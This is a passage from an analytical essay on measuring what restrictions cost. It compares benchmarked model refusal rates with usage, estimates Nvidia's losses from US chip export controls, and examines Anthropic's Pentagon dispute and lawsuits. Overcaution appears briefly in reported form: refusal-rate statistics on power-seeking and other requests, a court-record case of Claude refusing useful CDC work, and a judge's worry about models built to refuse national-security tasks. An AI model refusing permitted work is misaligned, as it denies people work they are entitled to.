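A seemingly simpler method, which doesn't use the dates, is to check whether models that refuse more have fewer users. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides refusal rates for this comparison. The researchers sent 24 models 768 requests each. Three quarters asked for help with gaining power or taking it from others, such as winning a post that would replace a public vote. The rest were other kinds of requests that models often refuse, such as inventing a cover story. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

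The paper also lists each model's share of the 24 models' requests over 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models. Martorell and colleagues use these shares to weight their results by real use, and they don't claim to measure how much usefulness is lost to refusals.

| Model | Requests refused | Share of usage |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35.2% | 1.1% |
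| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| Hy3 | 19.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3% | 9.0% |

Across all 24 models, the rank correlation between refusal and usage is about −0.18, where −1 would mean that every model that refuses more has less usage. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be chance. Luna and Kimi K3, for example, refused equally often, but Luna had almost 17 times the usage. The difference between the first and last rows is therefore not enough to show that refusals drive users away.

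Even a strong correlation wouldn't show how much usefulness the restrictions took away, because the models differ in many other ways, such as price, speed and whether a developer already uses the company's other products. Quality, as the paper measures it, doesn't explain Luna's lead, since Luna scored 51.2 on a combined test of knowledge and reasoning and Kimi K3 scored 67.8. The causation could also be reversed, if having many users makes a company more careful about what its model will do.

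The refusal rates and usage shares also come from different kinds of requests. Martorell and colleagues call the usage shares an imperfect proxy, because most people reach these models through apps such as ChatGPT, while OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. A developer who uses Grok 4.3 to fix code may never ask it for help in taking over a colleague's job, so its high refusal rate on such requests would not make it less useful to that developer.

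A comparison between models also leaves out any loss that all their users share. All 24 models refused more often when the user would take power from someone than when the user would gain it at nobody's expense. Refusal rates for requests to take power from someone ranged from 2.6% to 53.1%, so users with such requests could switch to a model that rarely refused them. If every model had refused half of these requests, users would have lost more, but comparing the models would not have revealed the loss.

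A change within one model would be better evidence. Suppose xAI cut Grok 4.3's refusals sharply without changing its price or abilities. An analyst could then compare the growth in requests on topics Grok used to refuse with the growth on topics it had always answered. Any extra growth on the first set would be an estimate of the use the refusals had prevented.

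## Lost revenue: Nvidia's H20 chip

A listed company has to tell its investors when a rule costs it a lot of money. These disclosures can help measure the effect of a restriction that prevents a sale altogether, where refusal rates and user counts don't help. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, published detailed figures for what it lost when the US government restricted one of its chips, the H20.

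### A chip designed around earlier rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The early rules mainly limited how fast a chip could calculate, so Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, primarily for Chinese customers. It has far less calculating power than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory is useful for running a trained AI model. Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, estimated the H20's computing throughput at 14% of the high-end H100's, according to Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs*. Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their H20 orders because of booming demand for low-cost models from the start-up DeepSeek.

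On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of its memory) or its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Nvidia (2025) said in a stock-market filing that the government's reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

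### What each figure measures

In the same filing, Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. It published the final charge and the lost sales on 28 May, with its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April (Nvidia, 2025).

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charge expected in April | up to $5.5 billion | First estimate of the cost of H20 stock and supplier orders that Nvidia could no longer use |
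| Charge taken | $4.5 billion | The same cost, after Nvidia found that it could reuse some materials |
| H20 sales before the rule | $4.6 billion | Revenue that Nvidia kept |
| H20 sales it couldn't ship that quarter | $2.5 billion | Revenue lost from 9 to 27 April |
| H20 sales lost in the next quarter | about $8.0 billion | Forecast of revenue lost from late April to late July |
| Gross margin with and without the charge | 61.0% and 71.3% | The $4.5 billion charge again, as a share of revenue |

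Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods. The gap of 10.3 percentage points in the last row equals the charge divided by the quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion, so listing the fall in margin as a further loss would count the charge twice.

The $4.5 billion is a write-down, an accounting charge that lowers the recorded value of goods a company no longer expects to sell as planned. Nvidia took the charge largely because the rule was unexpected. Chips take months to make, so when the government imposed the rule, Nvidia was holding finished H20s and had promised to buy more parts from its suppliers. With a year's notice, it could have sold its stock and stopped ordering, and the write-down might have been close to zero. It would still have lost the same sales in every later quarter. The size of a write-down is therefore a poor measure of how much it costs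 to keep a restriction in force.

Unsold stock does add to commercial pressure for a while. Nvidia had already paid for those chips, so if the government had lifted the rule in June, nearly all the money from selling them would have been profit. That added pressure ends once the chips are sold elsewhere, scrapped or obsolete.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days of the quarter before the rule, or about $64 million a day. The rule then kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion in the remaining 19 days, or about $132 million a day. Either Chinese demand was rising fast, as Nellis's account suggests, or Nvidia had scheduled large shipments for the end of the quarter. An estimate of the loss based on the earlier daily average would have been less than half of Nvidia's figure.

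### Counting the same chips twice

The two quarters' lost sales come to $10.5 billion. Adding the write-down would bring the total loss to $15 billion, but that total may be wrong, depending on which chips the write-down covers. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $30 to make.

| | Chip already made | Chip not yet made |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without the rule | $70 | $70 |
| Result with the rule | −$30 | $0 |
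| Loss caused by the rule | $100 | $70 |

If Nvidia has already made a chip, it loses the full $100 the buyer would have paid. The $30 write-down is part of that $100, so adding it would count it twice and give $130. If Nvidia hasn't started making the chip, it loses only $70, because it never spends the $30. Lost revenue overstates the loss on those chips, and Nvidia takes no write-down on them.

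Nvidia doesn't publish the H20's margin, but we can try two values. At the company's overall margin of 71.3%, the chips behind the $10.5 billion of lost sales would have cost $3.0 billion to make. At a 50% margin, they would have cost about $5.3 billion. Nvidia had already spent or committed $4.5 billion on H20s, so even at the lower margin it could have avoided only about $0.7 billion of production costs. If the written-down stock would have been sold in those same two quarters, the loss before any recovery was between $9.8 billion and $10.5 billion, and lost revenue happens to be a good approximation of that loss.

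That is no longer true once the stock is gone. In a later quarter with $8.0 billion of lost sales, Nvidia would lose $5.7 billion in profit at the higher margin and $4.0 billion at the lower one.

### About a tenth of revenue, before recovery

Nvidia earned $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and, according to a later results statement from Nvidia (2025), $46.7 billion in the quarter to July. That makes $90.8 billion in total. The gross share it lost is:

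**10.5 ÷ (90.8 + 10.5) = 10.4%**

The denominator should include the lost sales because we are comparing the loss with what revenue would have been without the rule. Dividing by actual revenue alone would give 11.6%.

The two-quarter average understates how fast Nvidia was losing sales, because the rule applied to only the last 19 days of the first quarter. For the second quarter alone, the share of revenue lost is 8.0 ÷ (46.7 + 8.0), or 14.6%. The $8.0 billion is Nvidia's forecast, however, and a company that wants a rule lifted has some reason to forecast a large loss. The forecast is at least consistent with the previous quarter, when Nvidia sold or would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s.

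### How much Nvidia could recover

Nvidia found another use for very little of the finished stock. Windsor had doubted that it could sell the H20 in other markets, where customers can buy much faster chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia sold some H20s outside China in the following quarter, for a benefit of $180 million, or about 4% of the write-down.

Nvidia's net loss on H20 chips not yet made could be close to zero, or it could even gain, if its production capacity is limited and other customers are waiting for every chip it can get made. A factory slot that would have gone to the H20 could then go to a chip for an American data centre, replacing the lost Chinese sale, possibly at a better margin.

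There is good evidence that customers were waiting. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call reports that cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity and that supply constraints persisted. A year later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). By then Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity. The US government also seems to have believed that Chinese and American orders compete. When it later agreed to license some chips for China, one condition was that the exports not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.

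The evidence against redirection is strongest for the first few months. Seven weeks after it learned of the rule, Nvidia forecast its revenue for the quarter to July and still expected to lose $8.0 billion in H20 sales. Revenue came in $1.7 billion above the midpoint of that forecast. Even if all of the extra revenue came from redirected capacity, which is unlikely, it would have replaced only 22% of the lost H20 sales. The true share would be higher if Nvidia had already included some redirected sales in its forecast, which it may have done, but a factory that stops making one chip in April can't deliver a different one in quantity by July.

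A lack of electricity or financing can limit sales, just as a shortage of chips can. VectorShift's summary lists both as constraints, along with memory and foundry capacity (a foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies). For example, a cloud company with no power for another data centre can't use the chips that China didn't get.

Suppliers generally seem to recover less than Nvidia could. In the New York Federal Reserve staff report *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value relative to what market movements would predict, and their profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also tended to drop Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no evidence that supply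 chains moved to the United States or to friendly countries.

A fall in share price has one advantage over lost revenue as a measure. Investors care about profit after recovery, so the fall should already allow for whatever resale and redirection they expect. But it also combines all future years' losses into one number, so the $130 billion can't be compared with a single year's sales. These suppliers' experience is a reason to doubt that redirection is automatic, but it is a weak guide to how well Nvidia did by 2026, because most of them didn't have customers waiting to buy everything they could make.

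The loss would be small if it were below 1% of Nvidia's total revenue, the threshold set earlier, which is about $0.47 billion in a quarter like that of July 2025. To get there from a loss of $4.0 billion to $5.7 billion on chips not yet made, Nvidia would have to recover 88% to 92% of it through redirection. Nothing suggests that it came close to this in 2025, but it could have in 2026 because of that year's shortages.

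### Licences came back and the sales didn't

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. The change is a natural experiment. If the US rule alone was costing Nvidia $8.0 billion a quarter in sales, most of those sales should have returned when the government relaxed it.

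The revenue share also gave the US government a financial stake in whether the chips were sold. At 15%, blocking $8.0 billion of sales a quarter would cost the government $1.2 billion. Before the arrangement, it could refuse licences at almost no direct expense, and Nvidia could press it only by lobbying.

Fortune reported that Nvidia told investors it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million, or 0.6% of the $8.0 billion that it had said it was losing in a single quarter. According to VectorShift, large purchase orders never came because of geopolitical issues and growing competition inside China.

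Uncertainty about US policy confounded the experiment. When Nvidia reported its results in late August, Kress said that the government hadn't yet published a regulation for the 15% arrangement, so buyers could reasonably doubt that the licences would last. But the missing regulation is a poor explanation for the loss of nearly all the demand.

The United States then loosened its restrictions a second time, for the H200, a more powerful chip from the same Hopper generation as the H20. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers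 for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States on the way to China faced a 25% tariff.

The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government then restricted the imports. In July 2026, *The Information* reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. In August, Nvidia assumed in its outlook for the next quarter that it would earn no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

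Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in that quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026. Kress gave the figure, which isn't for the H200 alone, on an earnings call on 17 November. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts it at about 2% of the quarter's revenue. The sales show that leaving China out of a forecast is a cautious assumption, which an analyst shouldn't treat as a prediction of zero sales.

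On the same call, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

| Period | US rule | Obstacles on the Chinese side | Nvidia's reported sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 April 2025 | H20 exports allowed | None evident in the sales | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| Quarter to July 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Unclear, since buyers couldn't get the chip | No H20s |
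| Quarter to October 2025 | Licences promised for a 15% share | Orders failed to materialize | About $50 million of H20s |
| Quarter to October 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing approved only limited imports | $2.4 billion of Hopper products |
| From 17 November 2026 | Same, with tighter rules on data centres abroad | Large imports still without approval | None planned |

### Washington, Beijing or Nvidia itself

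One way to assign the lost sales is to identify, for each date, which obstacle would have had to be removed for the sale to take place. In the spring of 2025, Chinese companies were raising their orders and Nvidia had the chips, but the US licence requirement stopped the shipments, so the loss in those weeks is attributable to the US rule.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA, cites people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. If Washington had abolished its licences then, those chips would have stayed in Hong Kong. They can't have made up much of that quarter's $2.4 billion, because if all of them had been included, each would have sold for $4,000, far below any price in the press reports. Both governments had restricted the same purchases,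 so removing only one restriction would have changed little. The same is true of the filter and the refusal training that block the same requests.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping makes the loss harder to attribute, because it's hard to tell who was responsible for the decision. It came a week after Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the exports, resigned amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with China, and a day after the US government tightened other export rules. If Nvidia gave up legal sales to reassure its regulators, it lost the money because of regulation in some sense, even though no rule forbade the sales. But it may equally have stopped because Beijing wouldn't let the chips in.

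Both Beijing and the American controls are arguably responsible for the revenue Nvidia lost after August 2025. Chinese officials restrict imports of Nvidia chips because they don't want to depend on American technology, and the controls gave them good reason to worry about that. Chinese chip makers also gained customers whom Nvidia wasn't allowed to serve. If the United States had never restricted chips, Beijing might have let Alibaba buy whatever chips it wanted.

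This is a disagreement about the baseline. Nvidia's loss from the US licence requirements for Hopper chips looks small if we compare the present with a world in which the US drops them tomorrow. It looks much larger compared with a world that never had export controls, but that comparison requires guessing what Chinese policy would have been for four years. I think the first comparison is right for judging the pressure to lift a rule now, though it would be misleading as a measure of everything the controls have cost.

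The US government loosened the H20 restriction without removing it, so whether the restriction was kept depends on how we describe it. Nvidia still needs a US licence to sell the chip in China, but the near-total block lasted only about four months before the government announced that it would start letting chips through, after a lot of lobbying by Huang. The government kept a stricter restriction on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips throughout. Nvidia asked for permission to sell them to China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

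The Blackwell ban is therefore the better example of a kept restriction, but there is no figure for it like the H20's. Nvidia never sold Blackwell chips in China, so it had no stock to write down and no shipments to cancel. The $10.5 billion measures the effect of Washington tightening existing controls by one step. It leaves out what Nvidia might have earned by selling China its best chips. There are only estimates of that amount, including Huang's public claims about the size of the Chinese market.

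### What Chinese buyers lost

These figures all describe the seller's loss, but the loss of usefulness falls on the companies that wanted the chips and on their customers. Prices in the unofficial market give some idea of that loss. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Servers with Blackwell chips, which buyers could get only by evading US controls, were priced at more than 20 million yuan each.

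Some of the threefold price rise might have happened without any restriction, because demand for AI computing grew enormously over that year. A better measure of the premium would compare the Chinese price with the price of the same server elsewhere, such as in Japan, on the same day. The 6 million yuan was also an asking price, and EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a sale at that level. It cites a university purchase in October that listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about 3.5 million yuan for eight. The rest of a server costs money too, but the difference of 2.5 million yuan suggests that buyers who shopped around could pay a good deal less than the quote.

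If we knew the premium, we could estimate the buyers' loss. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 1,000 servers at $300,000 each, but only 400 at $900,000 (these quantities are invented).

1. The 400 servers that they still buy cost an extra $600,000 each, or $240 million.
2. The buyers who drop out valued a server at somewhere between $300,000 and $900,000. If their valuations are spread evenly, each loses $300,000 on average, which makes $180 million for the 600 servers.
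3. The total loss to buyers is $420 million.

Middlemen collect much of the first $240 million, so that part is mostly a transfer for society as a whole, though it is still a loss for the users. None of that loss appears in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia could replace all the missing sales with orders from Texas, and the Chinese buyers would be no better off.

One way Chinese companies can recover some of the computing power is to buy weaker chips that the rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA. If Nvidia delivers them all, the order would be worth more than three times the H20 sales it lost in the two quarters of 2025, and would be by far the largest recovery for both Nvidia and the Chinese companies. But the H20 orders that were never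 filled in 2025 are a reason not to count this one until the cards are delivered.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. They have used data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. An engineer in Shenzhen who can use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia over the internet loses little from being unable to import it, apart from the rent and some inconvenience. Some companies have apparently obtained the chips outright. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell hardware. We can't tell from such patterns whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented elsewhere.

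On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this kind of remote access. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in saying so, but the remark suggests that renting abroad had been a reasonable substitute. An analyst could measure what remote access was worth by comparing what Chinese companies pay for an hour on a Blackwell chip in South-East Asia with what Indian or Japanese companies pay, before and after the rule.

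## What developers say a restriction costs them

Nvidia could put a figure on its lost H20 sales because it had orders it couldn't fill. Most restrictions don't show up in a company's accounts that way. OpenAI, for example, can't look up how many more people would have subscribed to ChatGPT if it wrote erotica. In such cases, the evidence is often what the developer's executives say, and they usually want something from their audience.

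### Which statements to trust

A statement deserves more trust when a false one would get the speaker into trouble. The table ranks four kinds of statement from most to least reliable.

| Kind of statement | Penalty if it is false | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts and other filed figures | Fines and shareholder lawsuits | Too low, because the company wants people to buy its shares |
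| Sworn court declarations | Prosecution for perjury | Too high, because greater harm helps the litigant's case |
| Remarks by a named executive | Embarrassment, and sometimes a lawsuit if the company is listed | Too high when lobbying against the rule, too low when reassuring investors |
| Marketing and statements of principle | Almost none | Either, because a large sacrifice looks principled and a small one reassures customers |

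The penalties deter lies about facts better than they deter bad forecasts. A judge can check whether a customer cancelled a $5 million order, but can hardly punish a finance chief for swearing that revenue "could" fall by billions.

Knowing whether a speaker is likely to overstate or understate a loss can be as useful as the ranking. If a company suing over a rule puts its loss at $10 million, that figure is probably an upper bound, whereas the same figure admitted by a company selling shares is probably a lower bound.

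The risk section of a prospectus is an exception, because companies list risks there so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding any. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, cover risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list includes its dispute with the Pentagon, which it warned could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, but it doesn't estimate the risk's size.

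In the rest of a prospectus, a company has more reason to understate what its principles cost. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is only one reader's impression, but it is consistent with that incentive.

### The two military limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military more freedom than its ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

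In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but refused to drop those two. Anyone who cites the two as restrictions that survived commercial pressure should also count the ones Anthropic dropped in the same negotiation.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and couldn't see what the military typed into Claude. The Pentagon could probably have broken the limits without Anthropic noticing, but it wanted a contract that gave no supplier a say in military operations. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's executives that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

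Hegseth said that if Anthropic still refused by 27 February 2026, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work.

### The lost contract and the blacklisting

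Anthropic could lose its Pentagon business and also other customers frightened by the blacklisting. To separate the two losses, we can ask what Anthropic would have lost if the Pentagon had switched to another supplier without blacklisting it. The Pentagon was free to do that, as the district court noted, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with the switch.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Finance chief Krishna Rao and two other executives estimated the damage in sworn declarations. Reuters summarized the declarations in a list published by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The last column of the table is a judgement about each item.

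| What Anthropic said it lost or could lose | Amount | Lost anyway if the Pentagon had just changed supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Yes |
| 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions | Mostly |
| Expected yearly public-sector revenue | Over $500 million | Only the Pentagon's part |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million expected | No |
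| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | No |
| A paused contract | $15 million | No |
| A financial technology firm's contract, cut from $10 million | $5 million | No |
| 2026 revenue across the whole business | "Multiple billions" | Mostly no |

The second row includes the word "mostly" because some of that work may have come through contractors. Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic would probably have lost much of the contractors' Pentagon work even if it had not been blacklisted.

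These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses several times. The specific deals outside the Pentagon come to about $300 million, if the $15 million contract isn't part of the $180 million in talks. Even if "multiple billions" means only $2 billion, those deals account for 15% of it. The rest is a forecast about customers who might leave. Some of the $300 million was also uncertain, since a bank that has paused its talks can resume them. Reuters's summary of the declarations also doesn't include how many years each deal would have run.

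The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Rao's forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 20 times that amount. By Anthropic's figures, most of the potential damage came from the government's response to the restriction.

Both kinds of loss count as commercial pressure. Anthropic could have avoided both by giving in before the deadline, and losing revenue because a bank is frightened off hurts it as much as losing the same amount because a rival gets a Pentagon contract. Anthropic held out, which is evidence against the claim that companies always yield to commercial pressure.

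But we can learn almost nothing about usefulness from the blacklisting. The financial technology firm that halved its contract had no use for autonomous weapons. It blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon, and it might have made the same cut if the government had blacklisted Anthropic over an unrelated matter such as a tax dispute. Only the lost Pentagon business comes from a customer that wanted what the restriction forbade.

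### The rulings so far

Two courts have heard the case, because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the government made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

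This disagreement affects how much of the loss can be attributed to the restriction. If Lin is right, a quieter company might have kept the same limits and lost only the contract. OpenAI's claim that its own Pentagon deal has the same core limits also suggests this. If the appeals judges are right, exclusion from all Pentagon work was a response to the limits themselves, so more of the loss is attributable to the restriction. On either view, the lost Food and Drug Administration business shouldn't be attributed to the restriction.

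The judges also described the harm very differently. Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to "cripple" Anthropic, while the appeals court had written in April of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Neither court audited Rao's forecast, so a judge repeating it doesn't make it more reliable. Lin relied on evidence that the government hadn't rebutted, and the appeals court was weighing one company's money against the conduct of a war.

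For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

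### Forecast and outcome

Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected" by the designation. Rao then swore that it could cost billions. The two claims are compatible because Amodei was describing whom the designation legally covered, while Rao was allowing for customers who might read it more broadly. But each also stressed the part that suited his audience, since Amodei was reassuring customers and Rao was trying to persuade a judge.

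Anthropic's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, later grew from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $47 billion by May. Both are unaudited company figures.

Anthropic may still have lost revenue because of the blacklisting. If its run rate would otherwise have reached $50 billion, the company was losing $3 billion a year in sales even as its revenue more than tripled.

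Past growth is a poor guide to what the run rate would otherwise have been. Anthropic said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. At exactly tenfold a year, $14 billion would have grown to about $25 billion in three months, $22 billion less than the company reported. An estimate with an error that large can't be used to detect a $3 billion loss.

It also wasn't a fair test of Rao's forecast, because he was predicting what would happen if the government's actions stood, and Lin suspended most of them after 27 days. Rao swore only that the designation could cost Anthropic billions, so later reports that present the money as already lost need better evidence than his declaration. For example, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters article in Defense News, says that, according to Anthropic, the designation "has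 cost it billions of dollars in lost business".

Anthropic's growth slowed later. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which thezvi considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. But thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly the time of year, and does not mention the Pentagon.

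Anthropic could run a better test with its own invoices. Rao predicted that revenue from defence contractors and other customers dependent on the Pentagon would fall by 50% to 100%. A difference-in-differences estimate could compare the change in revenue from these customers with the change from similar engineering firms that do no Pentagon work. A loss that large would be much easier to see in this comparison than in total revenue.

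The Pentagon business also shrank relative to the rest of the company. The $150 million a year in existing and expected contracts was 1.1% of February's run rate, just above the 1% threshold for a costly restriction. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, of which $150 million is 0.3%. The 0.3% figure is probably too low, because the Pentagon business would have grown too. Anthropic's public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December and January, and the company projected that it would reach billions within five years.

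### What the Pentagon gave up

The price of the forgone contract is still only a rough guide to the lost usefulness, because the Pentagon was paying for everything Claude did and the restriction ruled out two uses. As an invented example, suppose that a year of Claude is worth $170 million to the Pentagon without the limits and $150 million with them, and that a rival's model without the limits is worth $160 million. Each option sells for $100 million. The Pentagon switches to the rival and ends up $10 million worse off than with an unrestricted Claude, while Anthropic loses $100 million in revenue.

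There is little evidence of how much the two limits actually reduced Claude's usefulness. The Pentagon had used Claude under them from the start and, outside the negotiations over them, had given Anthropic only positive feedback. The court record describes one case in which Claude refused useful government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and the problem had nothing to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance.

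The appeals court was more worried about future losses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Such a failure could be a far greater loss than any contract. Estimating that loss would require the probability that Claude would stop mid-operation, and a written limit on use doesn't make it stop. But Katsas was also considering restrictions built into the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks.

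How much the Pentagon lost also depends on how good the substitutes were, and rivals had already loosened their own military limits. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). But it had an obvious reason to make the move look easy, and some workflows may have moved to worse models. Microsoft, which owns a stake in Anthropic, told the district court that some government suppliers might have no alternative to Anthropic's products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

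The government's actions are more convincing than either statement. While its lawyers were defending the ban, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in several sensitive areas. They had good reason to avoid looking dependent on Anthropic, so their interest suggests the substitutes weren't quite good enough.

### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic has also turned away customers without any government punishing it. In September 2025 it stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $100 million to $300 million a year would have been 2% to 6% of the company's revenue run rate, which was then a little over $5 billion. That is a larger share than the Pentagon contract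 represented, and it includes no losses from a blacklisting.

The estimate ranks low for reliability, however, because the newspaper didn't name the executive, nobody audited the figure, and it may not cover exactly one year. In February 2026, during the Pentagon dispute, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. "Several hundred million" sounds like more than "low hundreds of millions", although both could describe $300 million. By then Amodei was defending his company against accusations of disloyalty, so a larger figure helped his case.

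### Nvidia's $50 billion market

Jensen Huang's best-known figure for what export controls cost Nvidia is $50 billion. In May 2025 he told investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American industry. In August he gave about the same figure for Nvidia alone, as his estimate of the company's opportunity in China that year if it could sell competitive products there.

Fifty billion dollars a year is an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, about 56% more than the $8.0 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia forecast it would lose in the quarter to July 2025. Both figures could be right, because they use different baselines. The $8.0 billion is based on Nvidia still being able to sell China a chip designed around the earlier rules, and the $50 billion is based on it being able to sell something much better.

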